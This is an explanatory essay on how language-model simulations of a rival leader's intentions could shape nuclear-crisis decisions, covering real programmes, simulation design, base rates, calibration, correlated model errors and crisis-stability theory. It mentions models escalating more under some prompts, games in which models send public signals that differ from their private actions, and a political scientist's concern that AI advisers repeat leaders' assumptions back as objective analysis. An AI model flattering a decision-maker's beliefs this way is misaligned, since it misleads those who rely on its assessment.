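# How AI simulations of an adversary's intentions could affect leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis

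## What leaders must judge in a nuclear crisis, and where AI simulations enter

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between states in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and the leaders involved believe their next moves could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. Those leaders have to judge the other side's capabilities, such as how many missiles it has, where they are and how soon they could be launched. They also have to judge its intent, meaning what the rival government has decided or is inclined to do. Intent is much harder to establish, and in the last few years governments and companies have begun to build software that produces answers about it. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to a prompt. It can play a rival president, give reasons for that president's supposed choices, and carry an imagined crisis forward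 move by move. Such output is an adversary simulation. There is no public record of a leader using one in a nuclear crisis. Some specialists expect that these simulations would make war more likely, others expect that they would help leaders avoid it, and sceptics doubt that they would change much.

### Capability and intent

Suppose a satellite photographs mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The crews may be on a scheduled exercise. Their government may have sent them out to be photographed, as a warning. Or it may be scattering them because it fears an attack or is preparing one. The sensible response depends on which explanation is true, and leaders can't determine that from the photograph alone.

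Intelligence services exist partly to close this gap. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA, Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pen name) describes intelligence as a way for decision-makers to delegate observing and interpreting the world. Satellites can photograph missile sites, but American policymakers can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so intelligence services recruit people who have access to those deliberations or intercept messages. Without such sources, analysts infer intent from public statements, past behaviour and military activity.

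Leaders in a nuclear crisis can know what happened and still misjudge what the adversary intended, as some American officials did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 27 October, with Soviet nuclear missiles already in Cuba, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft there and killed its pilot. The Americans knew that a Soviet crew had fired, and several of President Kennedy's advisers took this for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. The group had agreed days earlier to destroy any battery that fired on a U-2, but Kennedy held off. Historians later learned that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without the approval of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was by then looking for a way out of the crisis.

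### Deterrence, warning and time

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that the attack would not be worth making. It works only if the rival believes that enough of the threatening country's weapons would survive a first strike and that its leader would use them. The rival must also believe that it will be spared if it holds back, since a government that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to wait. Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, for instance from a naval blockade to an exchange of fire at sea, and then to strikes on bases on land. Strategists call a sequence of such moves and countermoves an escalation pathway, whether or not anyone planned it.

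Early-warning systems watch for the last steps on such a pathway. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars then track the missiles. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Detecting the launch, checking the warning and getting everyone on the line take up part of that time, which could leave a president ten minutes or less to decide. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, the option of firing one's own missiles before the incoming warheads land. Sensors can be wrong, so the people who read a warning also ask whether an attack would make sense at that moment. They will judge the rival's intent by what they already believe about it.

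In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan (2025) contrasts launch on warning, where leaders may have minutes, with crises in which they have days or weeks to deliberate. Nobody is likely to consult a simulation of an adversary's president while warheads are in the air. But in a crisis that lasts nearly two weeks, as the Cuban missile crisis did, there is time to run simulations, brief leaders on the results, argue about them and run the simulations again. Leaders could still have the conclusions they drew in mind if a warning of attack came.

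In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president would normally consult the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the national security adviser and the commander of the nuclear forces, but none of them has a veto. Large staffs support this small group. American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. Adversary simulations are mainly relevant to planning, monitoring and deciding.

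### Forecasts, scenarios and games

Governments had ways of thinking about a rival's next move long before language models, and the new tools borrow from several of them.

Forecasting estimates how likely a stated event is, as in "There is a 5 percent chance that this country will test a nuclear weapon by December." One can check a forecaster over many such forecasts, because events given a 5 percent chance should happen about one time in twenty. Foresight explores what might happen without estimating how likely it is. For example, a planning staff might write out four ways a blockade could go, in order to find the assumption that all of its own plans share. A scenario can be useful in this way even if nothing like it ever happens, so it can't be scored like a forecast. Nuclear crises are rare and two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so planners have had little data to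 forecast from and have relied on foresight instead.

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players take opposing sides and make decisions in turn, while umpires decide the results. It can expose a plan that fails once an opponent resists. Wargames are slow and expensive, though, and each one follows only one of the many ways a crisis could unfold. Red-teaming is a looser practice in which an organisation assigns people to think like its adversary or to challenge its own plans and conclusions. The CIA has had a unit for this contrarian work, the Red Cell, since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

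Generative AI makes forecasting, scenario writing, red-teaming and wargaming easier, and in some respects changes them. A model can estimate a probability for any question at any hour, write several hundred scenarios in the time a staff needs for one, and play the rival in red-teaming whenever needed. Wargames change the most. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, observes that language models can play the actors, generate branches of the scenario, rule on ambiguous moves and summarise the lessons. Matlin regards this range as a danger, because the model's language then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. In a game among people, an umpire can tell an overconfident player that the missile missed, but that independent check is lost if one model both plays the actors and umpires. Matlin would bar such games from informing crisis response, or even ordinary planning, without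 a prior, auditable case that they are safe to use.

The same tools also blur the line between forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is, and foresight, which explores what could happen. Suppose a staff runs a simulated crisis 200 times from the same starting position, and 28 runs end in nuclear use. Someone will probably report a 14 percent chance of nuclear use. That figure looks like a forecast, but it came from counting simulated stories that nobody has checked against a record of real crises. Critics call this mix "synthetic foresight".

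### What is in use and what is planned

The clearest public example of a working adversary simulation is a CIA chatbot. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from January of that year, revealed that the agency had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Like the written profiles the agency has long kept on foreign leaders, the tool is meant to help anticipate what they will do. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, described it as already in production. The report did not identify the underlying model, say how often the virtual leaders were right, or say whether their answers had ever reached anyone other than the analysts.

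In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported a two-year timeline for putting AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quoted Ellis's assurance: "It won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, was less cautious in tone. He argued that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

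The American armed forces also have AI opponents, though of a different sort. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, combines software from Scale AI and Anduril with Microsoft's language models. According to Lovelace (2025), the unit wanted a system in which AI agents simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the command responsible for the Pacific was about to try Thunderforge in a headquarters exercise against a simulated enemy, the first use of such tools there. Air Combat Command says that players at a 2026 event used WarMatrix, a wargaming system built by the Air Force, to work through more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and that physics-based models helped settle the results. Harper's *Military service members to square off against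 AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Marines and other service members were preparing for a tournament against an AI-controlled adversary with drone swarms and carrier groups.

These military systems mostly deal with what an enemy force might do in a battle, where physical limits such as a ship's top speed narrow the possibilities. Whether a head of state would rather accept humiliation than fire a nuclear weapon is a different kind of question, and a system's success at predicting battlefield moves is weak evidence that it can answer it.

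Two newer American projects seem closer to simulating intent. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". Ender's Foundry is to speed up AI-enabled simulation so that American forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". Project Grant, listed under intelligence, is to transform deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets Ender's Foundry as concerning scenario planning and Project Grant as an effort to plan military postures more dynamically. Pressure with "interpretable results" seems to require some model of how the rival reacts, but this is an inference from opaque wording. Neither project's description mentions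 nuclear weapons or simulated leaders.

The strategy gave the projects six months to produce a first demonstration. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the official in charge, gave a congressional subcommittee a few more details about two of them, but no results for either (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He described Ender's Foundry as an advanced simulation environment for developing new tactics and improving how people and machines work together. It used data from live exercises, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was a partner. Project Grant would break down barriers between military and intelligence data, and the Pacific command was helping to lead it. That same month, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that one of the seven projects, the department's general-purpose AI platform GenAI.mil, was already running, while a senior official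 still described Project Grant by its aims. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported that work began in June on a related project, Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support.

In September 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs Ender's Foundry and Project Grant, still had the January wording for both projects on its website. The office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its existing programmes are to continue, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the redesigned website no longer gave basic details of the office's priorities and structure. As of late November 2026,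 both projects are best treated as funded plans with deadlines, and nobody is known to use either in a crisis.

Public evidence about other countries is thinner. The Chinese military has a decision-support system (software that gives people assessments or options and leaves the choice to them) called StarSee, which combines intelligence with a picture of the battlefield. It is not clear from public descriptions whether StarSee models foreign leaders. Russian military thinkers have presented AI as a way to eliminate uncertainty in deterrence planning, including nuclear deterrence, but this is an ambition rather than a system. NATO talks of "strategic anticipation", and in 2025 it bought a version of Maven, an American platform that combines battlefield data. The French defence firm Thales offers commanders ANTICIPE, a tool that combines wargaming with machine learning.

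Vendors' descriptions deserve some caution, because advertising a system for a purpose doesn't show how well it performs. According to Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026), Scale AI has promoted Defense Llama, a military adaptation of Meta's Llama 3 model, as an aid to "understanding adversary vulnerabilities", and the consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested systems that anticipate acts of aggression. A system can detect preparations, such as an army massing at a border, without determining what a leader intends.

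### From the model to the leader

An adversary simulation could influence a president who never uses it, because its output could pass through several staff first. Suppose missile launchers have left their bases, and an analyst asks an AI model playing the foreign president why. The model's output describes the move as a warning and predicts that Washington will back down. The analyst, who half believed this already, writes that the dispersal is "probably coercive signalling". A staff officer reduces the assessment to one line in a morning briefing. Because that line suggests the rival is bluffing, another staff lists a show of force first in the president's options paper. The paper that reaches the president mentions neither the simulation nor any doubts the analyst had.

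Shanahan worries about this route in particular. In September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he considered it all but certain that AI would influence nuclear assessments indirectly, through the intelligence and conventional military systems that feed them, and he warned that generative AI output could enter nuclear planning without attribution. He wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone has used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. According to Stanley, GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. Most of their work on it surely has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but a staff officer who uses a language model to draft everything else may well use one for a crisis briefing.

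AI simulations could in principle also reach a president without going through an analyst. Stanley described the Maven Smart System, the American original of NATO's platform, as a display shared by over 50,000 users, from deployed operators up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president. He was promoting his own programme, and a president with access to the display may not look at it. But one purpose of Agent Network is to embed AI agents in command systems such as Maven, so these systems could show leaders live predictions of a rival's next moves. No public evidence indicates that Maven runs adversary simulations today.

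A leader might also ask an AI directly what an adversary intends. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A human adviser can do the same, but colleagues usually know the adviser's leanings.

Frequent model replacement complicates all of these routes. The January strategy directs the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A simulated president could therefore run on one model in March and another in May, and might answer the same question differently. Tests of the first version would not establish that the second was reliable.

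Erskine and Miller distinguish automated systems, which could start hostilities on their own, from decision-support systems, which inform the people who make the final decision. Adversary simulations are decision support, so a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, such as the one the American and Chinese presidents made in 2024, does not restrict them. The dispute is over how these simulations will affect what leaders believe about the other side when they decide.

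## How an adversary simulation is built and what its percentages mean

An adversary simulation consists largely of text that people have written. A staff takes a language model, tells it whom to play, gives it material to read, decides which moves it may make, and reports part of the output. Each step requires judgement, and a different judgement could produce a different simulated rival. Suppose, for example, that the mobile missile launchers have left their bases and a staff wants to simulate what the rival president will do next.

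### From the role to the briefing

The staff first writes a role description, the part of the prompt that tells the model who it is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two invented nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One role description presents its leader, Premier Beta, as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic" and highly tolerant of risk. Such a description partly decides the simulation's answer in advance, because an analyst who thinks the real president is reckless will describe a reckless leader, and the model will then play one.

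A model's answers also depend on which country it is advising. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, identical crises and changed only the state the model was advising. The models selected a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, which the test could not separate from bias.

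The builders then give the model documents to work from. The prompt in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) includes background reading, a list of past incidents and a profile of each country. A government could add secret reports. But a rival's public threats are usually plentiful and its private doubts are rarely recorded, so a simulation that relies on speeches will probably reproduce the president's public stance without those doubts.

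The documents also include an account of the crisis, and its wording can greatly affect how much a model escalates. In one of Payne's scenarios, the player reads that the opponent may launch within hours and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A model that escalates after reading this is arguably just following its instructions. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 simulated games about American pressure on Greenland. All eight of their models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its starting level.

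The staff must also decide which moves are possible. Free-form answers are more realistic but hard to count, so many designers supply a menu. Payne's has 30 entries, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Jensen and colleagues offer five: no escalation, and the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. To see what their menu leaves out, they reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation. They then tended to combine the menu's options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. A simulation can't end that way if its menu has no private offers, no matter how many times the staff runs it.

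After both sides move, the simulation needs a way to determine what happened. Payne's game uses a formula that gives territory to the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap. Enough territory wins the game, so the rules themselves reward escalation. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame with the opposite bias, in which ChatGPT played Russia and a penalty for escalation rewarded caution. Other designers rely on a written summary. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a component called the world model summarises each turn for six simulated nations, which then respond. If the summary omits one nation's conciliatory gesture, the other five cannot respond to it.

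A run is one complete simulation from a given starting point. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can end differently. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five repeats of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. Designers therefore run a simulation many times and must choose what to vary between runs. Suppose half of the runs begin with a blockade and half with an airstrike. The overall share that ends in war depends on that split, which the designers may have chosen for convenience.

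Finally, someone decides which results the user sees. Jensen and colleagues' headline measure combines nuclear threats with nuclear use, and it ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 percent of answers for every model. A briefing that reported "nuclear options in 23 percent of cases" would be accurate, but most readers would overestimate how often the model chose to use nuclear weapons.

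### Three designs

Some simulations need only a few of these parts. The CIA's chatbot lets analysts question one simulated foreign leader. It needs no menu, second player or rule for resolving moves, and it produces no percentage unless the user asks for one. But the user steers the conversation, so an analyst who keeps asking what would make the president fire will eventually get an answer, and may never ask what would make him stop.

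Payne's design sets two models against each other. In every turn, each model writes an assessment of the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then produces a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Each side commits to its move before seeing the other's. Sometimes an accident replaces a nuclear-level action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended. This design can show how one side's misreading increases the other side's fear, which a conversation with a single leader can't. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

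*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a design with many more runs. Keay supplies a model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the process hundreds of times under varying conditions. One of his scenarios is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. This produces a distribution of outcomes, which Keay intends for exploration rather than prediction. In his runs, the first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its state was close to collapse.

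### What 82 runs out of 100 measure

Suppose the staff runs its simulation 100 times and the rival attacks in 82 of them. Another 100 runs would give a slightly different count, so the figure has a sampling error. The usual 95 percent margin for a share p of n runs is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7.5 points either way for these runs. If the staff kept running the same simulation indefinitely, the share of attacks would probably settle between 74 and 90 percent. With 10,000 runs, the margin would shrink to about 0.75 points.

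The margin of 7.5 points describes the precision of the simulation, not how closely the simulated president resembles the real one. All 100 runs use the same model, role description, documents and menu of options. If the role description makes the president too reckless, he will be too reckless in every run, and running the simulation 10,000 times would narrow the margin without correcting that error.

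*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) discusses this error in fields from weather forecasting to economics. "Model-land" is an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. Thompson and Smith argue that reading the frequency of an outcome in a simulation as its real-world probability implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect. The correction can be large. Climate models produced a range that was supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing the global temperature in 2100, but experts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the real chance to be only about two in three. Those models rest on physics and long records of measurement, and nobody has an equally solid basis for modeling a president's intentions.

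Adding more detail about the president may not make the percentages much more accurate either. Thompson and Smith point out that in some complex systems, a slightly wrong model can give wildly wrong probabilities, and adding detail can make a model less accurate. It is unclear how far their mathematics applies to crises between governments.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A simulation could be useful even if its percentages aren't true probabilities, as long as its results differ depending on whether an attack is coming. Suppose the staff raises a flag whenever more than half of the runs end in an attack. In tests on many past crises, this rule flagged 80 percent of those that led to an attack and 10 percent of those that didn't. A flag still wouldn't mean an 80 percent chance of attack, because that chance also depends on how often crises lead to attacks.

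The chance that a flagged crisis will lead to an attack depends on the base rate, which is how often comparable crises lead to one. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 100, and the system flags 80 percent of the crises that lead to an attack and 10 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 crises, 10 lead to an attack, and the system flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. So 8 of the 107 flags are correct, and the chance of attack after a flag is about 7.5 percent.

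A shorter way to the same answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article from the CIA's own journal, takes the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, its likelihood ratio is 2. The rule for combining it with earlier beliefs is:

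revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8. A base rate of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 99, or 7.5 percent. So the flag makes an attack far more likely than it was before, and an attack remains unlikely. The result changes a great deal with the base rate:

| Comparable crises that lead to an attack | Chance of attack after a flag | Chance of attack without a flag |
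|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 18% |

False alarms affect the reliability of a flag more than missed attacks do. Suppose 1 in 100 crises involves an attack, and a system catches 80 percent of attacks but also flags 10 percent of harmless crises. Only 7.5 percent of the crises it flags would then involve an attack. Catching every attack would raise that share to 9.2 percent, while cutting false alarms to 1 percent of harmless crises, with no improvement in catching attacks, would raise it to 45 percent.

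Nobody knows which row of the table applies to nuclear attack. Suppose a historian lists 20 nuclear crises, none of which ended in a nuclear attack. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, that record would be unsurprising. But even if the rate were 1 in 10, the chance of no attack in 20 crises would be 12 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). The record can't firmly rule out either rate, yet the same flag would mean a 0.8 percent chance of attack at the first and a 47 percent chance at the second. Historians would also disagree about which crises belong on the list. Payne adds that the record may suffer from survivorship bias, since the only nuclear crises available to study ended without nuclear use.

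The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) suggests that analysts can supplement such a thin record with expert opinion, models and data from similar situations. That is reasonable, but the resulting base rate is a judgement, and a leader ought to know who made it.

The 80 and 10 percent in the example are just as hypothetical. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so we can't measure how often a system would detect one. Tests on conventional crises could give some idea, but only if leaders behave similarly when nuclear weapons are involved, which is in doubt.

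A troop movement results from the rival government's policy, but a simulation's output is connected to the rival only through the model's training and the documents that the staff supplied. If analysts raise their estimate of the chance of an attack because a report says launchers have left their bases, and raise it again because a simulation that included the report ended in an attack, they have counted one observation twice. The simulation might still help them notice an implication of the report that they had missed, but it doesn't add a new observation.

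### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A reliability diagram checks this by plotting how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean its probabilities were too high.

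*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used such a diagram to test whether agreement among a model's answers can serve as a measure of confidence, putting each question to the model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1's answers agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models are far stronger in science, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. There is therefore little reason to trust a result just because 82 of 100 runs agree on it, especially when the question is an adversary's intentions and there is no answer key.

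Payne considers calibration against known patterns of human reasoning the key to using simulations like his. Weather forecasters can calibrate every day, but calibrating predictions of nuclear attack directly would mean waiting for attacks. The most anyone can do is calibrate a system on lesser events, such as whether a government will mobilise reserves or recall an ambassador, and hope that the result carries over.

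A calibrated system could still fail to warn leaders of an attack. If 1 crisis in 100 led to an attack, a system that reported 1 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same number before an attack as in every other crisis.

### When several models agree

Asking several models is an obvious remedy, but their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied together, because the models don't make their mistakes independently. If they did, five flags with a likelihood ratio of 8 each would have a combined ratio of 8 to the fifth power, or 32,768, which would turn a base rate of 1 in 100 into a 99.7 percent chance of attack.

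In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to an estimated 2.2 independent votes. The estimate comes from the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Unanimous panels were right 90.9 percent of the time, while equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Adding models would hardly help, because at that correlation the estimate never exceeds about 2.6 votes.

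By the same formula, five models count as about two independent votes. Treating them, very roughly, as two independent flags gives a combined likelihood ratio of 64 and a 39 percent chance of attack, compared with 99.7 percent for five independent flags. Five simulations of the same president might provide even less independent evidence, because the same staff would probably give all five the same profile and documents.

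When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows that agreement can still be quite informative when models err in different ways, but that a minimum level of shared error remains, which no measure of agreement can detect. In a nuclear crisis, these shared errors are the ones to worry about, for instance if every model has learned from the same mistaken literature about the rival.

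Agreement between models and people needs the same scrutiny. In his RUSI article, Keay reports that tabletop exercises with human players supported his simulations' finding about when nuclear use becomes plausible. But he also built lessons from such exercises into the simulations. If they were the same exercises, those lessons produced some of the agreement.

### What an honest display would show

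A staff that wanted to report its 82 runs honestly would show how the figure changes when the assumptions do. With invented numbers, part of the display might look like this:

| Version of the simulation | Runs ending in an attack, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 82 |
| A second analyst writes the president's profile | 47 |
| The menu includes a private offer | 39 |
| The report about the launchers is left out | 79 |

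The last row leaves out the launchers, the only new fact in the crisis, and the result barely changes. The 82 therefore comes mostly from the profile and the menu. A leader who saw only the first row would think the simulation had interpreted the launchers.

For tests without a correct answer, Jensen and colleagues also recommend reporting how much repeated runs agree, shuffling the order of the options, varying the state in question, checking whether the menu leaves out answers that models would otherwise give, and disclosing refusals and failures. Wolfe would have the simulated adversary list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. This would help a user spot bad reasoning, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its move.

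The display should also cover rival explanations, and simulations could be more useful for comparing them. Zlotnick's method is to assume each hypothesis in turn and ask how likely the evidence would be. A staff could do the same by telling the model in one set of runs that the president has decided to attack, and in another that he is bluffing. Suppose the simulated president sends out the launchers in 90 of 100 runs when he means to attack and in 75 of 100 when he is bluffing. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so seeing the launchers go out would raise a base rate of 1 in 100 to only about 1.2 percent. Zlotnick observed that evidence near the climax of a crisis is often this weak. By then the threats and alerts have already ruled out an innocent explanation, and troop movements are almost as likely from a government applying pressure as from one about to invade. The ratio still depends on how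 well the model imitates the president, but it measures how strongly the evidence favors an attack over a bluff, which is what the staff needs to know.

Sometimes it is more honest to show leaders no figure. Thompson and Smith worked with humanitarian agencies that have 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. They expect that forecasts for some hazards will contain almost no information, and they will advise the agencies to decide on other grounds in those cases. A simulation whose answer falls from 82 to 39 percent when someone adds an option to the menu probably also contains too little information to show leaders.

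## What crisis-stability theory says about beliefs and the decision to strike

A leader who sees a figure such as 82 percent still has to decide what to do about it. Since the 1950s, theorists of nuclear strategy have studied a general form of this problem, which is how much a belief that the rival may attack should affect the decision to attack first. Their central concept is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The classic work identifies which beliefs about a rival can push a leader towards war, and so where a simulation could affect the decision.

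### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that both prefer peace could still go to war if striking first carries an advantage, because each may fear that the other is about to strike. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). The Carnegie Endowment (2013) traces the theory of crisis stability to that book. Schelling's example is a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either could fire in self-defence, even though the other would only have fired for the same reason.

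Schelling asked whether this fear feeds on itself when both sides calculate. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 50 percent, above which war is certain. Below it, fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the original risk, because each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack.

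A gradual spiral appears only when Schelling changes his assumption about how people decide. Suppose the homeowner may shoot out of nervousness, and is more likely to do so the more frightened he is. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, which frightens the homeowner further. Governments can behave like this even if nobody panics. If cabinet members have different thresholds for attacking, more of them will vote to attack as the estimated danger rises. A government that fears an attack may also act on weaker evidence from its warning system. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to lower its own standard of evidence. In this model, if two sides are equally prone to deliberate attack, must have identical warning systems and can enforce an agreement,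 both would be better off agreeing to have no warning systems at all.

### When an estimate changes the decision

A simpler model shows when a leader should act on an estimate. Suppose a state loses F if it strikes first, S if it waits and the rival strikes, and nothing if neither strikes. F is more than zero because the rival will fire back with whatever survives. If the leader thinks the probability of an attack is p, the expected loss from waiting is p × S. The leader therefore prefers to strike when:

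p × S > F, which is the same as p > F/S

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) made the same kind of comparison in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* to evaluate American and Soviet forces. The rule is also a special case of a more general rule in Schelling's book that compares the odds of an attack with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. Here the first loss is F and the second is S − F, the first-strike advantage, which is how much less a state expects to lose by striking first than by letting its rival strike first.

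With S set at 100, the two cases below differ only in how much of the rival's force would survive a first strike.

| | Most of the rival's force survives (F = 90) | Little of it survives (F = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from striking first | 90 | 30 |
| Expected loss from waiting if p = 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected loss from waiting if p = 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Striking looks better once p exceeds | 0.9 | 0.3 |

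Suppose a leader reads the results of a simulation and raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5. If F is 90, waiting is still much the better choice. If F is 30, striking now looks better. The quality of the simulation is the same in both cases, but it changes the decision only when F is 30.

Secure retaliatory forces, such as submarines at sea, therefore reduce the influence of any forecast of attack. A leader's F depends on how much of the *rival's* arsenal would survive, so a government that builds missiles accurate enough to destroy the rival's silos makes its own decisions more sensitive to whatever its analysts and software report. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault, and argued that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The number of weapons is a poor guide to how secure a force is, since 200 bombers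 safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Kent and colleagues likewise concluded that cutting both arsenals would do little for stability, and might reduce it, unless the remaining weapons were also better protected.

A simulation by itself is unlikely to raise a low estimate to these thresholds. From a base rate of 1 in 100, reaching 0.3 would take a likelihood ratio of about 42 and reaching 0.9 would take 891, while the flag in the earlier example had a ratio of 8. But a leader whose estimate is already 0.2 needs a ratio of only about 1.7 to reach 0.3. A mediocre simulation is therefore most likely to tip the decision late in a crisis, when other events have already brought the leader close to the threshold.

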